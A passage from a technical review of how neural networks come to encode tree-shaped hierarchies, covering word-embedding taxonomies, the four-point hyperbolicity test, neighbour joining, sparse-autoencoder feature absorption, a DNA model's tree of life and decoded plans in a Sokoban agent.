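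To find the main directions of the cloud, we give each node a number, then replace each number with a weighted sum of all seven, using the nodes' scores with that node as weights. This changes the ratios between the numbers in most patterns, but some patterns are only multiplied by a constant. Such a pattern is an eigenvector, and the constant is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives one direction of the cloud, and the larger its eigenvalue, the further the nodes spread out along it.

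One pattern has +1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 everywhere else. "Plant", "animal", "organism", "bird" and "fish" are each equally far from "flower" and "tree", so the two contributions to each of their new numbers cancel. The new number for "flower" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, and for "tree" it is −1.80. So the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and by symmetry so is the pattern that separates "bird" from "fish".

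The general reason is that swapping two sibling branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. A pattern with opposite signs on the two branches therefore still has opposite signs after multiplication by the matrix, and its effects on the rest of the tree cancel. Likewise, a pattern with the same value at all nodes of a given depth still has this property after multiplication. The eigenvectors can therefore be sorted into depth modes, which vary only with depth, and branch splits, which have opposite signs on two sibling branches. The seven-node tree has three depth modes and four branch splits.

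With the fitted curve, the four strongest are:

| Direction | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |

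The other eigenvalues are 1.73 and 1.06, for depth modes, and 1.20, for a second split between plants and animals in which each category has the opposite sign from its members.

After the first depth mode, the directions divide the taxonomy from coarse to fine. Nava and Wyart prove that, in any symmetric tree where scores depend only on distance, the strongest split at a higher fork is at least as strong as the strongest split at a lower one. The table of scores for a small branch reappears as one corner of the table for a larger branch, and the largest eigenvalue of such a table is at least as large as that of its corner.

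The finer splits are also more sensitive to errors in the scores. If the seven words were unrelated, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.97. The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals is far from that value, but the eigenvalues 1.80, 1.80 and 1.73 are so close together that small errors could mix their directions. Nava and Wyart therefore compare whole groups of leading directions instead of matching them individually.

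### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

The main tests used 15-node subtrees sampled from WordNet, with two children at every fork and up to 5,000 subtrees for each root word. They compared the directions predicted by the fitted curve with those of two sets of real vectors: word2vec-style vectors computed directly from the Wikipedia scores, and Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

The comparison measures how much the top k predicted directions overlap with the top k real ones, for each k from 1 to 15. Random directions would overlap by k/15 on average. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions substantially better than two shuffled controls did. One control reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other, stricter control kept the 15 vectors of each subtree and only rearranged them among the nodes. A group of related words with no particular internal arrangement would match the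 predictions no better than this second control.

The thousands of subtrees make the sample look larger than it is, because only 21 root words had enough suitable words below them, and subtrees with the same root can share many words. There were 144 eligible roots for seven-node subtrees, and most still beat the stricter control. The words were also chosen to be easy cases, each with a single token in Gemma and one clearly preferred meaning.

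The result for Gemma also held without whitening, as long as the average vector was subtracted first. It therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates than Park and colleagues' right angles, which disappeared without whitening.

### Right angles and distances

The seven-node tree also shows why vectors built only from the fitted curve reproduce Park and colleagues' near-right angles. The cosine between the vector for the word "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird" is −0.60, so they are not at a right angle. But Park and colleagues represent a category by combining the vectors of all the words in it. If we represent the animal category by the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the cosine for the step to "bird" becomes −0.04. For the step from the organism category to the animal category, it is −0.02.

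But this doesn't require a tree. If we set every score between different words to zero, both cosines become exactly 0, for the same reason that the made-up bleggs formed right angles. Nava and Wyart's version of the test is more informative because it uses a separate sample of words for each category, as in Park and colleagues' strictest control. The cosines were still near 0, so co-occurrence can reproduce the part of the result that survived that control.

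These vectors do not form a Pythagorean embedding, in which squared distance is proportional to tree distance. The squared distance between two words at tree distance d is 2(f(0) − f(d)), which gives 2.79, 3.60, 3.84 and 3.91 for distances 1 to 4. It increases with tree distance but levels off almost at once, much as it does in White and colleagues' non-linear probe. A test for proportionality would therefore show a poor fit, even though the leading directions reproduce the taxonomy fork by fork.

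### An older account, about learning

An earlier theory linked taxonomies to the directions in a network. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) tried to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, before narrow ones. They studied a deep linear network, which has two layers of weights with no non-linear step between them. Each input represents an item, and the network learns to predict the item's properties.

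Suppose all four of our organisms grow, the plants have roots, the animals move, and each organism also has one property of its own. The table of items and properties then breaks down into separate distinctions, each with a strength s that reflects how much of the table it accounts for. If the network starts with almost no knowledge, it takes a time of about (τ/s) · ln(s/ε) to learn a distinction, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the tiny initial strength. A network with only one layer of weights takes about τ · ln(s/ε). With ε at 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

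| Distinction | Strength s | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Plants against animals | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Flower against tree, bird against fish | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, while the one-layer network learns everything at about the same time. Partway through training, the two-layer network temporarily and mistakenly predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that canaries and salmon are both animals but not yet how birds differ from fish.

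In both theories, an item's coordinate along a direction in the trained network is its number in the pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength. But Saxe and colleagues explain the order in which a network learns, whereas Nava and Wyart explain the relative size of the directions after training. Saxe and colleagues also build the hierarchy into their training data, a table of properties that they generate by passing properties down a family tree with occasional changes. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the hierarchy comes from running text, and no properties are supplied. Their tree also includes words for categories, such as "animal", whereas the items in the older theory are only the leaves.

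*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* shows that models like word2vec also learn their directions one group at a time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends Saxe and colleagues' analysis to predicting the next token. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

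Coarse-to-fine learning is weak evidence that a network stores categories. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 distinguishes classes of verbs before it distinguishes the verbs within a class, but *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) replies that a model storing only individual examples can learn in the same order.

### Geometry without a function

Word2vec's vectors have the predicted tree geometry, even though word2vec has no layers that could work out that a bird is an animal and no step that could look up a word's parent. Finding that geometry in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model has a mechanism for using the hierarchy. It supports the second of the three claims about trees, that the geometry mirrors the tree, but isn't evidence for or against the third, that the network uses it.

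The theory also leaves out most of what a transformer does. It gives each word one vector regardless of context, so it applies most directly to unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart also checked activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. The tree pattern was stronger than in the controls, but much weaker than in the unembedding vectors. The input was a single word such as "Animal", so this check provides little evidence about activations in the middle of a sentence, and even less about plans.

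In one case, however, geometry in activations seems to be largely a by-product, although it was natural to conclude that the models used it to make predictions. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on how language models reorganise their representations in response to a prompt, describes giving models a long random walk over a grid of unrelated words. After enough steps, the activations for the words formed the same grid, and the models predicted valid next steps.

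*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Some of a transformer's attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy information from the previous word into the current one. Others, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In a random walk, that word must be a neighbour of the current one, so the model can give valid answers without a map.

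Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the probability it gave to valid steps from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads cut it to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Those heads blend each word with a word next to it on the grid, and applying the same blending once to random vectors is enough to produce a grid. This does not easily explain why the grid appears only late in the text, since these heads work from the beginning.

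Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) that models could do little else with such a grid. After the walk, they showed the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models they tested were right about 40 percent of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75 percent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

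But Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that models partly use the structure. They mixed walks from two different graphs in one prompt, and the activations represented both layouts in perpendicular sets of directions. Patching late-layer activations from one run into another transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph. Steering along the difference between the graphs shifted predictions as intended, while control vectors of the same size did not. They conclude that the model copies earlier steps and infers the graph's structure in parallel.

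A model may still use geometry that originates in its training data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) also trace the loop formed by the months to co-occurrence. The loop survives even if they delete every co-occurrence of two months, because words like "ski" and "beach" still mark the seasons. They also point to evidence that language models use this kind of geometry, for example in arithmetic on cyclic quantities.

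The clearest example of useful geometry involves a tree. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a graph with many long paths leading out from one root. A model trained only on single edges placed the two ends of each path close together, although the two never appeared side by side in its training data. They then trained it to name the first step towards a given endpoint, and it did so with high accuracy on paths held back from this second round of training. When they froze the vectors so that no such geometry could form, models failed to learn the task.

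This result also suggests that the geometry doesn't come from the data alone. A plain lookup table of edges fits the same data, and on small graphs training reached such a table in two steps, compared with about a hundred for the geometric solution. The models still ended up with the geometry, so something about how networks learn must favour it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can explain this only for a much simpler network.

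### What might do the same for goals

Both theories suggest how ordinary training could give goals a tree-shaped geometry, though extending them from words to goals is conjecture. In recipes and records of agents at work, steps that serve the same subgoal usually occur close together, as related words do in Wikipedia. Such steps may also have similar consequences, so a network that learns to predict the results of its actions would be learning from data much like Saxe and colleagues' table of properties.

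Unlike taxonomies, plans have steps that come in an order. Suppose the scores between the four tea-making actions depended only on how many steps apart they are, and not on subgoals. With the same curve as before, the strongest split would still put "fill kettle" and "switch it on" on one side and "fetch cup" and "add leaves" on the other. In a tree, the two actions on each side share the same coordinate, whereas in a plain sequence the four coordinates are in the proportions 1, 0.54, −0.54 and −1. This difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. Examples in which the cup sometimes comes first would help, because "switch it on" and "fetch cup" would then no longer always be neighbours in time.

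## Finding a hierarchy without knowing it in advance

The studies of parse trees and taxonomies checked a network's vectors against a known tree. Researchers have no known tree for an unfamiliar agent's goals, so they need methods that work from the activations alone. One method tests whether a set of distances could come from any tree. Others draw the tree that best fits the distances, or look for features that are active in nested patterns.

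### The four-point test

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add up the distance within one pair and the distance within the other. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. The table shows this for the four actions in the tea tree, and then for the same four actions placed at the corners of a square with sides of length 1:

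| Split | Tea tree | Square |
|---|---|---|
| fill–switch and fetch–leaves | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| fill–fetch and switch–leaves | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| fill–leaves and switch–fetch | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

In the tree, a middle path runs from "boil water" through "make tea" to "prepare cup". The two kettle actions hang from the "boil water" end, and the two cup actions hang from the "prepare cup" end. The last two splits each cross this path twice, so their sums are equal, while the first split never crosses it. Any four nodes of any tree have this layout, although the middle path may have length zero.

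Delta is half the gap between the two largest sums. It is 0 for the tea tree and 0.41 for the square. *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space* (2012) defines the delta of a larger set as the highest delta among all its groups of four. A thousand points contain about 41 billion such groups, so researchers often test a random sample. A small delta means that the distances between the points are close to distances in some tree. According to *Coresets for Farthest Point Problems in Hyperbolic Space* (2025), any n points can be fitted to a tree so that the error in each distance is at most a constant times delta times log n.

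Delta also grows with the size of the set. A large square grid has a higher delta than a small one, though it is no less tree-like. *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* (2026) argues that for a finite set, delta depends mainly on the diameter, the largest distance between two points. Researchers therefore usually divide delta by the diameter. For the square, this gives 0.41/1.41, or about 0.29.

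### Noise that passes and a tree that fails

Random points in thousands of dimensions pass this test almost perfectly. Suppose every coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, any two points are about 90.5 apart, give or take 1. The three sums are all close to 181, so delta is typically about 0.45 percent of the diameter. Even the highest delta among 2,000 sampled groups would be about 2 percent.

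These points resemble a star-shaped tree, with each point at the end of its own spoke about 45 long, so no two points are grouped more closely than any others. A low delta is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if it is clearly lower than in a shuffled control, such as one that permutes each coordinate separately among the points. Even then, something other than a hierarchy might have lowered it.

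A perfect Pythagorean embedding fails the test slightly. On the path from "fill kettle" through "boil water" and "make tea" to "prepare cup", neighbours are 1 apart, nodes two edges apart are √2 apart, and the ends are √3 apart. The three sums are 2, 2.732 and 2.828, so delta is 0.048, or 2.8 percent of the diameter. By this score, an exact copy of a tree looks less tree-like than typical random noise. With squared distances, the sums are 2, 4 and 4, and delta is 0. Anyone who expects a Pythagorean embedding should therefore run the test on squared distances.

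### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

Researchers have computed delta for game-playing agents as well as for language models. For language models, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, describe their work as the first systematic study. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt and layer, they took the activations of all the prompt's tokens, sampled 2,000 groups of four, and divided delta by the diameter. This gave 818,904 measurements. These are the median scores for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

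| Prompts | Input layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Coding tasks | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Questions that invite false answers | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are far from tree-like and that the final layers are often much more so. They suggest that the middle layers have to represent many kinds of structure at once, which the final layers compress into what is needed to predict the next token. Model size made little difference, but specialisation mattered more. On coding tasks, the final layer of a version trained for code scored 0.438, compared with 0.676 for the base model. They add that a low score doesn't prove that a model stores an explicit tree.

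But the paper's formula cannot produce any of the scores in the table. It uses straight-line distances, for which the ratio of delta to the diameter cannot exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

The ceiling follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points A, B, C and D in flat space, as *Approximating optimization problems in graphs with locational uncertainty* (2022) notes:

AC · BD ≤ AB · CD + BC · AD

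*The Four Point Condition* (2021) presents the four-point test as a close relative of this inequality. If we replace the sum on the right with the larger of its two terms, and then replace each product with a sum, we get the condition that a tree satisfies.

To derive the ceiling, we label the points so that AC + BD is the largest of the three sums and AC is at least as long as BD. We write p for AC, q for BD, M for the second-largest sum and L for the diameter.

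1. AB + CD and BC + AD are both at most M. Two numbers that add up to at most M have a product of at most M²/4, so Ptolemy's inequality gives pq ≤ M²/2. Therefore M ≥ √(2pq).
2. Delta is (p + q − M)/2, so it is at most (p + q − √(2pq))/2.
3. If q is at least half of p, this bound increases with q. It is therefore highest when q equals p, where it is (1 − 1/√2)p. Since p can't exceed L, delta is at most 0.293 L.
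4. If q is less than half of p, a different argument is needed. The direct route from A to C is no longer than the route through B or the route through D. Adding these two comparisons gives 2p ≤ AB + BC + AD + CD ≤ 2M, so M is at least p. Then delta is at most q/2, which is less than L/4.

The square shows that a set of points can reach the ceiling, but none can exceed it.

Every median that Yang and colleagues report is above 0.293. The lowest is the 0.310 in the table, where three-quarters of the measurements were at 0.296 or higher. The middle layers also exceed a looser limit, which is half the diameter. Delta can't exceed this limit for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), because the argument in step 4 that delta is at most q/2 uses only that rule.

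No obvious single change to the formula explains the scores. Some researchers double delta before dividing, which would raise the ceiling to 0.586, still far below 0.995. With squared distances, the ceiling would be 0.5. If the scale were accidentally reversed, the score of 0.310 would mean 0.690, which is also too high. The scores must have come from some other calculation, and the paper doesn't point to any code that would show which.

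The calculation does seem to measure something consistent. In a further test on 50 coding prompts, the code-trained model scored lower than the base model on every prompt, and the difference on the code the models generated persisted under other distance measures. But without knowing what the program computed, nobody can tell whether a lower score means a more tree-like geometry.

The stated formula would have had its own problem in the middle layers, where one extreme token can push the score close to zero. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's activation jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that such extreme activations appear only in intermediate layers. It draws mainly on Llama and Qwen models, the families that most of the Atlas covers. If one token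 lies 1,000 units from the others, which are all within 2 units of each other, the diameter is about 1,000. Delta is still at most 1, half the largest distance between two ordinary tokens, so the score is at most about 0.001.

The middle layers should then look almost perfectly tree-like for a reason unrelated to hierarchy, whereas Yang and colleagues report the opposite. Leaving out the first token would help, as would dividing each group's delta by that group's diameter, which fits the argument in *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* that the size of each group matters.

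### Drawing the tree

Even a correct delta doesn't show how the points group together, which is what a researcher most wants to know. Biologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can measure how much living species differ but can't observe most of their ancestors. One of their standard methods is neighbour joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei introduced in 1987. It takes a table of distances between the leaves of an unknown tree and reconstructs the branches.

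The method repeatedly finds two neighbours, replaces them with a newly inferred parent, and continues until it has connected everything. It can't simply choose the closest pair, because a leaf on a long branch is far from everything, including its own sibling. Instead, it gives each pair of leaves i and j a score that corrects for this:

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) · d(i, j) − Rᵢ − Rⱼ

Here n is the number of leaves and Rᵢ is the sum of the distances from leaf i to all the others. The algorithm first joins the pair with the lowest score.

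For the four tea actions, every R is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The score for "fill kettle" and "switch it on" is 2 × 2 − 20 = −16, and so is the score for the two cup actions. Every other pair scores 2 × 4 − 20 = −12. The method therefore joins the two kettle actions under a new node, at a distance of 1 from each. The distance from this node to any other leaf k is (d(fill, k) + d(switch, k) − d(fill, switch)) / 2, which is 3 for both cup actions. Joining the cup actions in the same way leaves a branch of length 2 between the two inferred parents.

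The parents are "boil water" and "prepare cup", which weren't in the table of distances. The method can't find the root, "make tea", because it lies partway along the branch between them and nothing else splits off there. Placing the root requires other information, such as depth.

The correction matters when branches have unequal lengths. If the branches to "switch it on" and "add leaves" were 4 long instead of 1, the closest pair would be "fill kettle" and "fetch cup", at a distance of 4. The method would still join the right pair, "fill kettle" and "switch it on", because their score would be −28, lower than the closest pair's −24.

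Inner branch lengths can distinguish trees that have the same delta. A star and the tea tree both have a delta of 0, but a star's inner branches have length zero, while the tea tree's inner branch is twice as long as the branches to its leaves. Neighbour joining always produces a tree, so it would produce one even for the random points in 4,096 dimensions. But for a typical group of four of those points, the inner branch would be about 0.6 long, compared with about 45 for the branches to the leaves.

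Another measure for any four points is the gap between the two largest of the three sums, divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest. This ratio is 0 for a tree with a real inner branch, 1 for a square, and about 0.5 on average for random points. Unlike delta, it separates a branching tree from noise, and a distant outlier doesn't shrink it by inflating the diameter.

For an agent, each leaf could be the activation at one moment of a task, and the inferred parent nodes might correspond to subgoals. A researcher would need to check that the same branches appear in other samples of moments and disappear in a shuffled control. The branches would also be unlabeled, and they might group moments by vocabulary, position in the text or the objects in view rather than by subgoal.

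### When a child feature absorbs its parent

Sparse autoencoders can help with labels, because they break activations down into parts that people can often interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and almost all of the weights f are zero. A direction together with its weight is called a feature, and the feature is active when the weight is above zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few active features. Researchers then try to work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is active.

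A hierarchy should appear as nested features, with the parent feature active whenever one of its children is. But training a sparse autoencoder to use few active features at a time works against this. Suppose an agent's activation while it boils water is the sum of a "make tea" direction and a "boil water" direction. The autoencoder could use one feature for each. It could also learn a single feature for the sum and keep the "make tea" feature inactive whenever the agent is boiling water, which reconstructs the activation equally well with one fewer active feature. Anyone relying on the "make tea" feature would then wrongly conclude that the agent drops the goal of making tea while it boils water.

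Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell it. Instead, a feature specific to "short" activated, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". This feature was about five times as active as the "starts with S" feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" information. After they removed the "S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

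Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy example with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one direction (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the autoencoder instead learned one feature for the parent without the child and another for the two combined. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models. The rates were higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. An auditor who trains a larger autoencoder to see more detail may therefore miss the general concepts.

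Absorption could be a clue to an unknown hierarchy. In the toy example, the child feature responded only to the child, but its direction in the reconstruction also contained the parent. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for this mismatch, though they warn that other things might cause it too.

A merger in the other direction is also possible, in which the parent replaces its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this saves more than it costs. Suppose k children of the same parent are active, and each adds its own perpendicular component of length α to what they share. Using only the parent's feature loses these components, which adds kα² to the squared error, but it saves k − 1 active features. If training charges a penalty λ for each active feature, the parent alone is cheaper when

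λ > α² · k/(k − 1)

With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the switch occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value. The penalty therefore partly determines how many levels of a hierarchy appear, regardless of what the network contains.

### Dictionaries with levels

One remedy is to train the general features to reconstruct the activations without help from the specific ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries. The smallest contained 2,048 features, the next contained those and 4,096 more, and the largest contained 65,536 in all. Each dictionary had to reconstruct the activations on its own. If the smallest dictionary had a "starts with S" feature that did not activate on "short", it could not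 use a feature from a larger one to fill the gap, so training discourages such gaps.

Their tests on Gemma-2-2B compared this design with an ordinary autoencoder, with an average of 40 active features per token:

| Measure | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

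The small loss in accuracy is expected, because absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same number of features. Training also took about 50 percent longer. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features at the same level can still be redundant, and a second training run may not find the same ones. This is a serious limitation for discovering a hierarchy, because a level that appears in only one run may be an artifact of the autoencoder.

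Matryoshka training sorts features into levels but doesn't link each child feature to its parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds these links into the dictionary. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the general feature is active and picks at most one refinement. For example, one general feature was active on text about marriage and had refinements for engagement and divorce. The design follows the idea from Park and colleagues that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a step that separates corgis from other dogs.

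The design reduced absorption and made the features less dependent on language. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the end of an English sentence with those for its French translation. On average, 8.4 of the 16 features appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary autoencoder.

But this autoencoder would describe any data in two levels, because it can't describe them any other way. To show that the levels are in the network, one would have to compare the autoencoder's output for real activations with its output for shuffled ones, or show that the links predict something they weren't fitted to.

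*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common rule for finding hierarchy easily produces false links. Under this rule, one feature is the parent of another if it is active in nearly every case where the other is. The rule made a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on the political words. Another feature, active on about a fifth of all tokens and with no clear meaning, counted as the parent of most of the interpretable features.

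Cao and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child is active, and counted a parent-child pair only if both features' directions were among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's. The time feature fails this test as a parent of the political words because it contributes nothing to their meaning.

They also built an autoencoder with up to four levels, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. During training, it reassigns inactive children to parents that need more detail. On GPT-2 small, it found many more pairs that met both requirements than earlier designs did, and it roughly matched Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3 percent of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. But the dictionary contained many features that were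 never active, and some of its links still failed the second requirement.

Cao and colleagues also tested an autoencoder based on Park's right angles. It reconstructed the activations best, but had more absorption than an ordinary autoencoder.

For plans, the rule about joint activity can also identify the wrong parent. A feature for the goal "make tea" should stay active for the whole task, but so should features for the kitchen, the user's writing style and anything else that persists. Any of these could look like the parent of "boil water". Varying the task would help separate them, for example by having the agent boil water for pasta in the same kitchen.

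A tree may also be the wrong shape for the dictionary. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that most structured autoencoders allow each child only one parent, though some features need several, as "boil water" does when it serves two goals. Its method accepts a set of parents only if the set explains the child better than any smaller subset does and the child adds something of its own.

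Single features can also hide a larger shape because each covers only a small piece of it. For example, Goodfire found a curved surface in a language model on which words are arranged by how they sound, from "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to "wire". The features that reconstruct it have labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" and "statistical correlation terms", and it is hard to tell from these labels that the features belong together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes how to recover such surfaces without labels, by grouping features whose activity is statistically related and then examining the space that each group spans. The method has found various curved surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. A similar search might find trees, but Goodfire's examples are curved surfaces.

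### The tree of life in a DNA model

Researchers have found a much larger tree in Evo 2, a network trained on DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in genetic sequences from more than 128,000 genomes, totaling 9.3 trillion letters, according to *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, an announcement by its developer, Arc Institute. Nobody gave it an evolutionary tree, but related species have similar DNA, so identifying a sequence's species should help the model predict the rest.

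Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* examined more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers picked stretches of 4,000 letters at random from each genome rather than comparing the same gene across species, because similar DNA in that gene would have produced similar activations whatever the model had learned. They averaged the activations over the second half of every stretch to get one vector per species. They used layer 24 of 32, where probes were best at identifying taxonomic groups.

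They then measured distances along the surface on which these vectors lie. To do this, they linked each species to the 27 species whose vectors were closest to its own in angle, then found the shortest route through these links between every pair of species. Route length rose roughly linearly with evolutionary distance, the total branch length between two species in a standard tree based on 120 genes. The main exceptions were the largest distances, nearly all of which involved one unusual order of bacteria that lack cell walls.

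In a Pythagorean embedding, a straight line makes long tree distances too short, so a route through neighbours can measure them more accurately. The route from "switch it on" to "fetch cup" through their parents and "make tea" has four steps of length 1, which matches the tree distance exactly. This works because the embedding of the tea tree includes the parents as points. Goodfire's data does not include ancestral bacteria, so routes have to pass through other living species and can be accurate only where the sample includes enough close relatives.

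Goodfire also looked for a flat version of the tree, using a method similar to a structural probe. They learned a linear map to ten dimensions in which the angles between species matched evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 on the species used for fitting and about 0.9 on whole branches they had held out. These ten dimensions contained about 70 percent of the variation between the species vectors, so the tree accounts for much of how the averaged vectors differ.

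Only part of this counts as finding a tree without knowing it in advance. Goodfire linked neighbours using the activations alone, but used known taxonomic groups to choose the layer and the known tree to judge the distances. It also fitted the flat map directly to the known tree.

The geometry may also come from simple statistics of DNA. Species differ in how often each letter and short combination of letters appears in their DNA, and close relatives tend to have similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict positions in the ten dimensions from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent something like these frequencies, with the tree appearing because they are similar in related species. This resembles Nava and Wyart's explanation for taxonomies of words, in which the tree comes from the statistics of the text. Goodfire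 did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether Evo 2 uses these distances to predict DNA.

Matching distances is also easier than recovering the branches. Two species can be about the right distance apart even if the activations place them on the wrong side of a fork. Neighbour joining would be a stricter test because it could build a tree from Evo 2's activations alone, which biologists could then compare with the known tree fork by fork. An agent's plans have no known tree, so researchers could instead check whether the branches predict what the agent does next.

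## Plans inside networks that play games and solve puzzles

In a few small networks, researchers have located plans by checking what they could predict about later moves from the activations. They then edited the activations to see whether the moves changed. Games suit this work because the rules are simple and anyone can compare a decoded plan with the network's later moves. None of these studies aimed to find a subgoal tree, but they show what forms a plan can take.

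### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The studies below all use a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs all three layers three times before each move. It is trained model-free, meaning it learns from rewards without a built-in simulator for trying out moves.

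In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the next box to leave it would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the activation at that square, yet both did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations at the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store this information at the square it concerns.

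The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. The network extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

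They then tried to change the plan. In 200 purpose-built levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In another 200, it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. These are the success rates, with vectors from random probes as a control:

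| Layer edited | Agent's route, % | Random control, % | Box's route, % | Random control, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The direction vector marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest itself. This is good evidence that it uses the arrows to plan, though the advantage over the control is modest for boxes in layer 1.

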